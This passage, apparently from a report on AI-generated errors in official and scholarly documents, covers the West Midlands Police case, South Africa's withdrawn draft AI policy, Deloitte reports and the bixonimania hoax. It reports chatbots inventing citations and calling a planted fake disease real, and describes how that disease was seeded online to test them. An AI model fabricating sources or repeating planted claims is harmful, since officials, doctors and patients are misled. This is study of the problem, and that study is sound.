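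The IOPC's allegations divide responsibility in a similar way. It is investigating a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It is also investigating a senior officer for allegedly failing to ensure that the report was accurate, and Guildford for possibly failing to ensure that it was properly scrutinised. Only the first allegation concerns the use of AI, while the others would still apply if the false claims had come from a newspaper.

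### Consequences and new rules

On 14 January, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs that the case proved the need for a legal duty of candour on all public officials. Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026) records that she also promised to return to the subject of police use of AI when she published her police reform plans. Guildford left his post that month, and Scott Green became acting chief constable.

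In August, the IOPC announced that it had served notices on five people. It is investigating Guildford, the staff member and a senior officer for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The IOPC stressed that a notice does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

West Midlands Police has said that it no longer allows AI in similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The ban may be hard to apply because ordinary search engines now place AI-written answers among their results. Bradley's question about Google shows the difficulty, since an officer could follow a rule against chatbots and still copy an AI's answer from a search page.

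The inspectorate published its final report on 4 September 2026, under a new chief inspector, Michelle Skeer. It called for a government review of public safety at events and made 36 other recommendations. It asked the College of Policing to update its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI, and said that chief constables should robustly check the quality of any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI's help.

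The inspectorate also wants new rules for the groups that receive such assessments. By the end of 2026, the UK Resilience Academy, a government training body, is to publish guidance that organisers and group members should declare their use of AI and always have a person verify its output. An earlier plan for revising the national guidance did not include AI among the main changes. Ben Crabb (2026), in *Safety Advisory Groups (SAGs) update*, listed these as the role of chairs, declarations of political interests, a way to escalate difficult decisions and new training.

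A duty to declare AI use would have done little good in Birmingham if it had depended on the person who ran the search, because that person had used Copilot without authorisation. The quality checks are more promising because they do not depend on anyone's honesty about the source. Checking a fixture list would have caught the invented West Ham match. But the force already had an intelligence unit to check its material, and the report went to the safety group without going through that unit. The new checks will help only if commanders cannot send out an assessment without them, especially when rushing to defend a decision they have already made.

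## Government reports that cited research that does not exist

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's government published a draft national policy on artificial intelligence for public comment, with the Cabinet's approval. It withdrew the draft 16 days later because at least six of the 67 works in the reference list did not exist. Such references are called fabricated citations. The draft presented invented evidence to the whole country, whereas West Midlands Police had relayed an invented event to a local committee.

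Similar errors have appeared in a White House report on children's health, in publications of the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and in reports that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for governments in Australia and Canada. In each case, people outside the organization responsible exposed the errors.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wrote the 86-page draft. According to TechCentral, a South African technology news site, the draft proposed seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission and an AI Ethics Board. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) noted in February that the draft had cleared the government's socio-economic impact assessment and that the department had briefed Parliament on its progress. The Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March.

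In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, Tyronne McCrindle, who runs the civic organisation Article One, recalls that he first wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, to ask for a longer comment period. Days later he learned that someone had found a fictitious journal in the reference list, so he looked more closely and identified six sources that seemed to be fabricated. When the minister's office would not commit to an extension, he wrote back about the apparent fabrications. The news site News24 published its own findings the next day, 25 April. Editors of three real journals had told it that they never published the articles credited to their journals.

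Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. In *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), SAnews, the government's news agency, quotes him as saying that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the draft's credibility. South Africa was apparently the first country to withdraw an official document over AI hallucinations. SAnews reported that the Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, and ITWeb described a formal notice dated 12 June that withdrew the draft "in its entirety".

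Malatsi and his officials explained themselves to a parliamentary committee on 26 May. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives the fullest account of the hearing. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the department's most senior official, said that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the policy without disclosing it. She traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. Khusela Sangoni-Diko, who chairs the committee, asked whether fictitious references in South Africa's policy had come from that document. According to Joburg ETC, a local news site, Jordan-Dyani replied that this was part of the ongoing investigation.

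The fake references give a reason to doubt the Chilean explanation. MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026) lists all six, and every title mentions South Africa, including "AI Ethics in South Africa: Implications for Trust and Fairness in AI", supposedly from 2021. A Chilean document would be unlikely to cite six studies of South Africa. It seems more likely that a chatbot supplied local sources when someone adapted or edited the text, though the department has not confirmed this.

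Every stage of review failed to catch the fakes. Malatsi said he had gone through the policy many times himself. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) quotes him months later describing his office's feedback as "very, very robust" from the first draft on. But *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its title from his admission that the office had not checked the references. Ministers and officials discussed what the policy should do, and apparently assumed that the drafters had dealt with the evidence.

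Within days, News24 found made-up references in another policy paper the Cabinet had recently approved, a Home Affairs white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) reports that the department suspended a chief director and was about to suspend another director. Cabinet approval evidently does not mean that anyone has looked up the sources.

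Committee members worried that the two suspended officials in Malatsi's department would become scapegoats. Malatsi conceded that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". He thought officials should disclose their use of AI, but also that the department needed checks that would work even when officials did not disclose it, which it lacked when it published the draft.

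Malatsi appointed seven unpaid experts to review the policy, assess its evidence and recommend changes, while the department remained responsible for writing it. In May, the plan was to publish a new draft in January 2027. By October, the target was to get it to the Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only afterwards (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). In late November, the officials rewriting the policy told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them on it (TechCentral, 2026, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy*). The fabricated citations will therefore have delayed public consultation by at least 11 months.

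### A White House report, an EU agency and a consulting firm

The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released the "Make America Healthy Again" report on 22 May 2025 as a common scientific basis for health policy. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that at least seven of its citations were faulty. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, explains that four of these cited papers that do not exist and three misrepresented real papers. The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the references contained a string of characters that ChatGPT users have reported seeing in its output. This suggests that someone pasted ChatGPT's output into the reference list, but it does not show which references ChatGPT produced. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, referred questions about AI to the health department, which did not reply to PolitiFact.

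ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, admitted that two of its 2025 reports on cyber threats cited sources that AI had invented. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, told the magazine Der Spiegel that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong. That is about 5%, compared with at least 9% of the references in the South African draft. Both figures could understate the problem, since a footnote can lead to a real page that does not support the text.

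In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report on enforcing welfare rules, which Deloitte had written for A$440,000, or about US$290,000. A researcher spotted references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Deloitte corrected the report and had to refund part of the fee. In the new version, it disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that runs OpenAI's models.

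The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page Deloitte report on its health workforce in May 2025. The report cost almost C$1.6 million. In November a local news outlet, the Independent, found that the report cited invented papers and credited real researchers with work they had not done. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor at Dalhousie University, said that the paper credited to her did not exist and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. Deloitte said that it had not used AI to write the report, but had used it "to support a small number of research citations".

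| Document | Faulty references | Who exposed them | What the issuer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 invented | Article One and News24 | Withdrew the draft |
| White House health report | 4 invented, at least 3 misrepresented | NOTUS | Posted a corrected version |
| ENISA threat report | 26 of 492 footnotes incorrect | University researchers | Admitted the errors |
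| Deloitte report for Australia | Invented papers and court quotation | A researcher | Corrected it and refunded part of the fee |
| Deloitte report for Newfoundland and Labrador | Invented papers, some under real researchers' names | The Independent | Corrected it |

These cases cannot show how often governments catch such errors, because a fabricated citation that an official removes before publication doesn't make the news. They do show that hiring a consulting firm doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the citations. A government that hires a firm pays partly for its care, and readers see two trusted names on the report. But the government may assume that the firm checked the sources, and the firm's staff may know that the government won't check them.

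A contract gives the client some power over a careless contractor. Australia could recover money from Deloitte, whereas the South African department could only discipline its own staff. Canadian procurement rules now also require bidders to disclose every way they intend to use AI.

### Why a false reference persuades

Readers take a reference as a sign that a study exists, that the writer has read it and that it supports the claim. Because anyone can look the study up, a reader who hasn't done so may feel that she is relying on the study, though she is still relying on the writer's word.

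Until recently this trust was mostly reasonable. Careless writers misread studies or copied references from one another, but few invented references, because inventing a plausible one took effort and an intention to deceive. A chatbot can produce one in a second for a writer who doesn't mean to deceive anyone. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher whom Tuquero interviewed, said that models asked for references will often make something up if they find no exact match, "especially if prompted to support a specific point".

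Goldman's likelihood ratio shows how much invented references weaken citations as evidence. Suppose that writers who have a supporting study always cite it, and that only 1% of writers without one would invent a reference. Seeing a reference then multiplies the odds that a study exists by 100. If the writers without a study use a chatbot that gives 80% of them a reference anyway, a reference looks the same to the reader but multiplies those odds by only 1 / 0.8, or 1.25.

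The fake references also had the surface features that readers use to judge a source. According to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*, the false references followed the normal format and cited real journals. Those in the US health report had realistic digital object identifiers, the permanent codes that publishers give to articles. One cited a particular issue of JAMA Pediatrics, a leading medical journal, but that issue contained a different article by different authors.

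Checking whether a cited paper exists takes a few minutes, but each reader has reason to leave it to somebody else. A minister expects the drafters to have done it, and the drafters may see the reference list as clerical work. Malatsi told MPs that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", according to ITWeb. A member of the public who sees that the Cabinet approved a document has even less reason to check its references.

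A spot check could have worked in South Africa. If 6 of 67 references are fake and a reviewer picks some at random, the chance that she finds at least one is

1 − C(61, n) / C(67, n)

where n is the number she checks and C(61, n) is the number of ways to choose n references from the 61 assumed to be genuine. With five references the chance is 38%, with ten it is 64% and with 20 it is 89%. Checking all 67 at five minutes each would have taken less than six hours. Software can now do much of this work, although a program that only tests whether a work exists would have passed the three real papers that the US health report misrepresented.

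### False references under true claims, and under false ones

A false reference can be cited for a claim that is true and well supported elsewhere, or it can be the claim's only support. The US health report contains both kinds. The corrected version lets readers tell them apart, because the government had to find real evidence for each claim or change it. Tuquero compared the two versions.

| Claim resting on invented papers | What the corrected version contains |
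|---|---|
| About 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | A real 2024 source, which gives 21% and 17% |
| Antidepressant advertising uses vague symptom lists and is linked to inappropriate requests from parents | Advertising "is believed to encourage" use of such drugs, with a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001 |
| An estimated 25–40% of mild asthma cases are overprescribed | Evidence of overprescription of oral corticosteroids for mild asthma, with no percentage |

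The claim about anxiety and depression in teenagers was roughly right, but the false reference misled readers about how the government knew it. The claim's accuracy did not depend on the cited source, just as a chatbot's correct guess does not become correct because a doctor repeats it. The reference also wasted the time of anyone who tried to look it up.

The asthma claim did more damage, because a doctor or parent who read that 25–40% of mild cases are overprescribed oral corticosteroids, which are anti-inflammatory drugs, might well have hesitated over a prescription. Harold Farber, the lung specialist whom the report named as lead author of the nonexistent article, told NOTUS that the claim was an "overgeneralization" of his research. Farber's actual research did not support the figure. Once the reference was discredited, the figure had no other source, and the government deleted it.

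The advertising claim falls between the two. The corrected version cites a real source for a weaker, more general statement, based on data that were more than 20 years old.

A statistic may be correct even if the cited paper does not exist, because another study may have found the same thing. But a quotation is a claim about what someone said, so an invented sentence attributed to a judgment is a false quotation even if the judge would have agreed with it.

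### The defence that the substance was unaffected

Leavitt blamed the faults in the health report on "formatting issues" and said they did not "negate the substance of the report". Deloitte wrote in the corrected Australian study that the changes "in no way impact or affect" the content, findings and recommendations. Deloitte's Canadian firm said it "firmly stands behind" its recommendations and that the corrections did not affect the findings.

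This defence has some merit. A long report can rest on interviews, administrative records or the writers' own analysis, with published research only as background. Several independent studies may also support the same conclusion, so losing one makes little difference. Dirk Brand, a legal consultant and lecturer at Stellenbosch University, made a related point about South Africa in Currency's *SA's AI policy needs a reboot*. He thought the fake references were a serious failure but no reason to abandon the policy process.

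For the US health report, though, the defence is plainly wrong. The four invented papers supported three claims, and the government weakened one and removed the figures from another. Correcting a formatting error would not have required either change. The report may still have been broadly right about children's health, but its "substance" includes the numbers that a doctor or legislator might use.

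Deloitte's defence of its Canadian report is also hard to accept as it stands. The Independent found that the report used invented papers to support conclusions in its cost-effectiveness analyses. These analyses compare what a measure costs with what it achieves, so an invented result can change which option looks best. Deloitte could have addressed this problem by publishing the calculations with and without the false sources.

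In the Australian case, Deloitte itself decided to keep its recommendations when it corrected the report. It had been paid for those recommendations, so it had little incentive to find out whether they were wrong. The firm may have kept them because other evidence supported them, or because it did not want to reopen the work. An outside reviewer would have to rebuild the argument from the real sources to tell which.

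A replacement source does not prove the original claim either. Someone looking for a paper to support a sentence already written will often find one, whether the sentence is right or wrong, and will be tempted to ignore papers that contradict it. The new source for the anxiety figures is more convincing than most replacements, because its numbers could have fallen outside the original ranges but did not.

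A fake reference is a reason to doubt the rest of a document, even if it supports nothing important. If nobody noticed that a paper did not exist, probably nobody checked the text against it, and there is no reason to think that the drafters checked the genuine papers more carefully. The health report, for example, misrepresented three genuine studies. Correcting the known fakes leaves such errors in place until someone reads the remaining sources.

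Malatsi rejected the defence, and South Africa has gone further than the others in re-examining the content. The experts' task includes challenging policy positions and assessing the evidence for them, as well as replacing flawed citations (Polity, 2026). By July the government had decided to issue guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy, according to *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (van Rooyen, 2026). This change does not show that the fake citations had distorted the original draft, because critics had attacked its substance before anyone noticed the fakes. The investor Stafford Masie, for example, had objected to the number of new bodies it would create.

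South Africa also lost the most from its response. The White House replaced its report almost immediately and carried on, while Malatsi lost at least 11 months and apologised on television. Officials elsewhere may conclude that a quiet correction is better, just as someone who passes on AI-generated material and cares only about being trusted may prefer not to disclose AI use.

### Whether later documents copied the fakes

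A false reference in a government document can keep spreading after the document is corrected, because other writers may copy it without looking up the study. Each copy makes the nonexistent study look better established, although by Goldman's argument the copies add no evidence. The risk is greater for an official report than for an anonymous website, because many writers would trust a government bibliography. Medical journals have printed fabricated references too.

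It is not known whether this happened with any of the references in these cases. The chance was smallest for the South African draft, which circulated for 15 days before it was exposed, and the US health report, which circulated for about a week. The Deloitte report for Newfoundland and Labrador was available for about six months, and Paoli found it was still on the government's website two days after the Independent's article. A web archive also has a copy of the original health report, so people and search tools can still find the asthma figure with its invented source.

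The only suspected copying between official documents is from the Chilean text into the South African draft. If Jordan-Dyani's account is right, the South African officials carelessly trusted a bibliography because another document had already printed it.

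## An invented disease that reached a medical journal

In November 2024, the medical journal Cureus published a study that described bixonimania as a new form of dark circles around the eyes. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, had invented the disease earlier that year to see whether chatbots would repeat a false medical claim. Readers could not find the works cited in the government reports, but anyone could open the bixonimania paper that the Cureus study cited and read that its participants were "made-up".

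### How the team planted the disease

Osmanovic Thunström got the idea while teaching. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that few of her students, and few people in AI, understood where language models get their information. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying web pages since 2007. She wanted an example students could follow from the first mention of a disease online to a chatbot's answer.

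To make the claim look credible to software and hurried readers, she invented a university, because universities rank highly as sources, and a researcher, because people trust individuals more than companies. Her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium in March 2024, then uploaded two preprints (papers published before peer review) to Preprints.org on 26 April and 6 May.

The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), presents a randomised trial in which people exposed to blue light for four weeks developed pink eyelids. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", and the title ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design". The stated funder is the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in The Simpsons, "for its work in advanced trickery". A dermatologist would also have noticed that patients were sorted into Fitzpatrick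 skin types such as Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI, and that the "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are mostly green, yellow and red. Three of the nine references are to articles about bixonimania in real journals, and those articles must be invented too.

The abstract, the summary that search tools usually display, looks much more normal. It includes the odd skin types and wavelengths, but the plainest warning, the words "made-up", appears only in the body of the paper.

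### What the chatbots answered

Chris Stokel-Walker reported on the experiment in Nature on 7 April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes some of the chatbot answers he described. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that Perplexity also treated the disease as real.

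Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she rejected the more likely explanations and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

The speed of the answers suggests that the chatbots found the disease by searching the web, since companies usually take months to train a model on new text. The first preprint went online on 26 April and the second in May, so the blog posts alone may have produced some of the April answers. Osmanovic Thunström had expected that there would be too few blog posts to matter and that some filter would keep the preprints out.

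The answers show that the chatbots could repeat the claim, but not how often they did. Gemini evidently used the team's material, because it gave the cause the team had made up. Copilot's remark is vague enough that a chatbot might make it about any unfamiliar medical word. Asking Copilot about another invented disease, one with nothing written about it online, would help to show whether it had also used the team's material.

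A medical style seems to help false claims get past a model's safeguards. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues gave 20 language models 3.4 million prompts, using hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 scenarios approved by clinicians. The models' safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from invented ones written in familiar clinical language.

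Two years after the hoax began, ChatGPT still gave inconsistent answers. In March 2026 it told Nature that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later it called the disease real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. Several chatbots corrected their answers after Nature's report, but by then a search for the word brought up articles explaining the hoax. Correct answers now are poor evidence that a chatbot would recognise another invented disease.

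### One sentence in a dermatology paper

The study in Cureus came from three dermatologists at a medical college in Haryana, India. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical name for dark circles around the eyes. Patients with mild darkening averaged 3.1 hours of screen time, and those with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours. In the discussion, the doctors wrote that bixonimania "is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They added that research on the mechanism was under way, and cited the second preprint.

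Everything in that passage could have come from the preprint's abstract, which calls the disease "recently identified" and "hypothesized to be linked to blue light exposure", and recommends further research on the mechanism. The doctors left out "hypothesized" and described the recommended research as already under way. The invented disease also turns eyelids pink, but most of their patients had brown discolouration.

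The doctors' own data linked screens with dark circles but could not show a cause, and they acknowledged that their study had no control group. The false randomised trial fitted these findings and seemed to show that blue light was the cause. The police in Birmingham had likewise accepted false claims that agreed with their existing view.

People are also poor at judging whether research is genuine by how strange it sounds. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, by two social scientists at the University of Cambridge, describes an event at which four people presented research and the audience voted on who was lying. The two honest researchers got the most votes. One lost credibility partly because she was presenting work she had not contributed to, and one voter thought the other's field, galactic archaeology, had "too cool a name to exist". The event was entertainment with only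 four speakers, so it proves little, but it suggests that jokes in a paper are a weak safeguard even when people notice them.

Nature contacted Cureus about the citation while preparing its report, and the editor-in-chief retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publication. *Retraction* (2026) attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, which led the editors to lose confidence in "the accuracy or provenance of the work". The authors disagreed. The editor evidently reasoned that authors who had cited one paper without reading it might have been careless elsewhere, but he did not allege that the patients or measurements were invented. Preprints.org withdrew Izgubljenovic and colleagues' preprint on 10 April, three days after Nature's report.

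### The loop and its missing link

The story suggests a loop in which each step makes the next more credible. The chatbot's answer sounds well founded because it draws on a preprint that looks academic. The answer leads a researcher to the preprint, and a journal publishes the researcher's citation of it. Chatbots can then rely on the journal.

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The team published false papers in academic form | The papers and the team's own account |
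| Chatbots described the disease as real | Recorded answers from April 2024 |
| A chatbot led the Cureus authors to the preprint | None, so this step is an inference |
| A journal printed the claim as fact | The article in Cureus |
| The journal citation made chatbots more confident | Osmanovic Thunström's observation |

Nobody has shown how the Cureus authors found the preprint. They might have asked a chatbot, but an ordinary search for "blue light" and "periorbital" could also have found it. Their reference list gives the correct title, authors and web address, which rules out a garbled citation invented by a chatbot but no other explanation. The two other irrelevant references suggest careless selection, which was happening long before chatbots existed.

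But researchers do find references this way. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a Nature feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found that a dental journal had cited a paper of his that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as Nature, and its digital object identifier did not lead to his work. A co-author of the dental paper said the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had checked them all, but that the corrupted one had slipped in during drafting.

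Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that chatbots ranked bixonimania higher once a peer-reviewed journal had mentioned it. The citation is a plausible cause, but companies were updating their models during the same months, and she did not isolate its effect.

By the end of 2024, a reader could find two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article about bixonimania. All five traced back to one team, so counting them as separate sources would mislead someone even if no chatbot was involved.

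### Text passed from one AI to the next

The preprint's warnings were small details in the body of the text, which a summary can easily leave out. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured how much of a text disappears when AI models pass it along. They gave a text to Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 such chains for each kind of text.

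They write the process as

s(t+1) ~ T( s(t) | C )

where s(t) is the text after step t, C is the fixed instruction and T is the model, whose output varies by chance. Each new text depends only on the one before it. If one copy of the model drops a detail, later copies can restore it only by guessing.

One of the five studies used a 195-word invented news story about library renovations that contained 26 specific details. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details (34%) remained. Most of the loss happened within the first 20 steps. If every step had removed the same share of the remaining details, only about a fifth would have been lost by then. A short chain can therefore cause much of the loss that a long one does, which matters because few real texts pass through 100 models. Names and places tended to survive, while quotations, attributions and expressions of doubt were among the first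 to disappear.

Another study began with texts that expressed different degrees of certainty, and they all moved towards moderate confidence. People found the texts produced by these chains more credible and polished than the originals, even though the texts had lost evidence. But readers remembered fewer facts from them and saw less balance between viewpoints.

The experiment used a single model, and an instruction to share "the important parts" encourages it to leave out the rest. People also drop caveats when they retell things. The word "hypothesized" in the preprint disappeared in one step on the way to Cureus, and the person who dropped it may not have used AI.

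### How many papers cite work that does not exist

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues looked for invented references in biomedical papers and published the results in a letter to The Lancet on 7 May 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they scanned 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive. Of the 125.6 million references in those papers, they checked the 97.1 million that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and excluded the other 23%.

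An automated system looked for the references in scientific databases, and AI helped to distinguish fabricated references from real works cited with, for example, a shortened title. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) gives a total of 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. That is an average of about one reference in 24,000 and one paper in 880, but the rate rose steeply over time.

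Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports the yearly figures and a 12-fold increase in fabricated citations over two years. The 12-fold figure is apparently for references rather than papers, because the share of affected papers rose about sixfold from 2023 to 2025 and tenfold by early 2026. The table lists these shares alongside two other counts that Naddaf and Quill describe.

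| Papers examined | Share with at least one invented or untraceable reference |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, 2023 | 0.04% (1 in 2,828) |
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.22% (1 in 458) |
| Biomedical papers, first seven weeks of 2026 | 0.36% (1 in 277) |
| Three computer science conferences, 2024 | About 0.3% |
| Three computer science conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Publications from five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% |

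The last row comes from an analysis of just over 4,000 publications by Nature's news team and Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software. The software ranked the publications by suspicion, and journalists checked the worst 100 by hand. They found invalid references in 65 and only genuine ones in 22, and could not settle the other 13. If the rate held for all scholarly publishing, more than 110,000 publications from 2025 would contain an invalid reference.

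The Columbia audit probably undercounts. An invented article has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could include it only if a person or software had attached one by mistake. The other analysis covered all subjects and did not depend on identifiers, which may explain much of the difference.

The increase in fabricated references began in earnest in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. The timing does not prove that AI caused the increase, but chatbots do fabricate references. When researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health, nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated, and 45% of the rest contained errors.

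None of these counts would include the Cureus paper on account of bixonimania. The preprint was real, and the authors cited it correctly.

### What publishers check

Several publishers now screen references when authors submit a paper. Frontiers built its own AI tool, which flags possible problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some turn out to be harmless. IOP Publishing runs Grounded AI's software on submissions to all the journals it owns. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the Review of International Political Economy, uses plagiarism software to find references that don't match known works, then checks them herself. In January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions for fake references, and bars the authors from resubmitting the work.

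The software mainly narrows down what a person has to check. For a 2026 machine learning conference, the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations and sent 9,000, or about 1.3%, for manual checking. The organisers rejected papers after confirming that they cited invented references. Grounded AI's chief executive reports that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch most problems before publication.

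Publishers handle hallucinated references differently. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain them, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the errors neither affect the conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct. The dental journal corrected its reference to Cabanac's work after publication, but the editors of another journal retracted a review of cancer drugs in September 2026 because they could not establish whether its references were valid. *Statement of retraction* (2026) records that the authors admitted fundamental errors in the references but disagreed with the retraction.

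The role of the reference in each paper may justify some of these differences. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that an invented citation can amount to fabricated data when citations are the data, as in a literature review. A review of cancer drugs is worth little without its sources. By this argument, the doctors in Haryana made a less serious mistake, because they cited bixonimania in passing and their measurements of 250 patients did not depend on it.

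Cureus says it published 108,394 articles between 2009 and April 2026, after several rounds of review, and retracted 227 of them, or 0.2%. That rate depends as much on how often anyone checks the articles as on how sound they are.

Most of these checks would have passed the bixonimania citation, because the preprint existed and the reference to it was correct. Some tools also flag retracted sources, so they should catch new citations of the preprint now that Preprints.org has withdrawn it. In November 2024, only someone who opened the preprint could have stopped the claim. An author or reviewer could have done that in a few minutes.

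### Whether researchers should plant false papers

The experiment put people at risk without their consent. Someone with sore, pink eyelids might have accepted a chatbot's diagnosis and delayed treatment for a real infection. The preprint also falsely stated that a review board had approved the trial and that the participants had consented, assurances that readers use to judge whether a study treated patients properly. Three doctors lost a publication, partly because of a deliberately deceptive paper.

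Osmanovic Thunström replies that her team consulted doctors, patients and others to make the hoax as harmless as possible. The disease was mild, and its name ends in "-mania", a suffix doctors use for psychiatric conditions, so medical readers had reason to be suspicious immediately. She also warns that people with worse motives could plant medical claims in the same way. A malicious version would probably promote a dangerous treatment and contain no jokes, so there is a good case for learning about the weakness from a harmless example.

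Her reply justifies the choice of disease better than the length of the experiment. Copilot and Gemini had already described bixonimania as real in April 2024, before the team posted its second preprint, which the Cureus paper cited. The team left that preprint online for nearly two years. If it had withdrawn the preprint in summer 2024, the Cureus authors, who were still collecting data in July, might never have found it. But then the team would not have learned that a peer-reviewed journal would print the claim, which is arguably its most important result. The team could have limited the harm by agreeing a withdrawal date with Preprints.org beforehand, but that would have warned one of the organisations whose screening the hoax was testing.

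## An expert witness and two federal judges

Nobody who handled the bixonimania paper at Cureus stood to gain by opening the preprint it cited. In a lawsuit, each side has a reason to check the other's sources, because a false one can discredit the evidence based on it. In November 2024, opposing lawyers took two weeks to expose invented references in a Stanford professor's sworn evidence. In July 2025, lawyers found similar errors in rulings by two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, but those rulings already had legal force.

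### The placeholder that GPT-4o filled in

Minnesota makes it a crime, in some circumstances, to spread deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI) to harm a candidate or sway an election. Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson sued, arguing that the law violated the right to free speech, and asked a federal court to suspend it. On 1 November 2024, the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, responded with declarations (written statements under oath) from two academics. One was Jeff Hancock, director of the Stanford Social Media Lab. According to Minnesota Reformer's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024), he charged $600 an hour and had been an expert witness in at least a dozen other cases.

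Hancock's declaration cited two articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* reproduces his sworn explanation. He had outlined his points in Microsoft Word and pasted some of them into GPT-4o with a request to draft a short paragraph. Where he still needed a source, he had typed "cite" in brackets as a reminder. He believes GPT-4o treated the reminder as an instruction, because the paragraphs came back with complete references in its place. He then edited the text extensively, but because the reminders were gone, he forgot he had never added the sources.

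His method for catching missing references worked only if he could see the gaps, and GPT-4o had made the draft look finished. He normally runs the citations in his academic articles through reference software, but he didn't do so for the court.

He knew the risk, having told Stanford's news service in 2023 that the best language models were accurate "50% or 70% of the time" and could make things up. The doctors in Pakistan who accepted planted errors had also taken a course on evaluating AI output.

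Ellison's office had relied on Hancock to find the literature and did not know about the fakes. The opposing lawyers reported one of them to the court on 15 November. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, found the other while writing about the case on his blog, as Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Volokh Conspiracy* (2024) recounts. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above search results, then described one of the invented articles as real. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Androids Dreaming of Electric Sheep* (2024), Volokh suggested that his own post might be partly responsible, because software might miss that he had quoted the reference as an example of a fake. The summary stopped appearing within days.

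### Why the judge refused a corrected declaration

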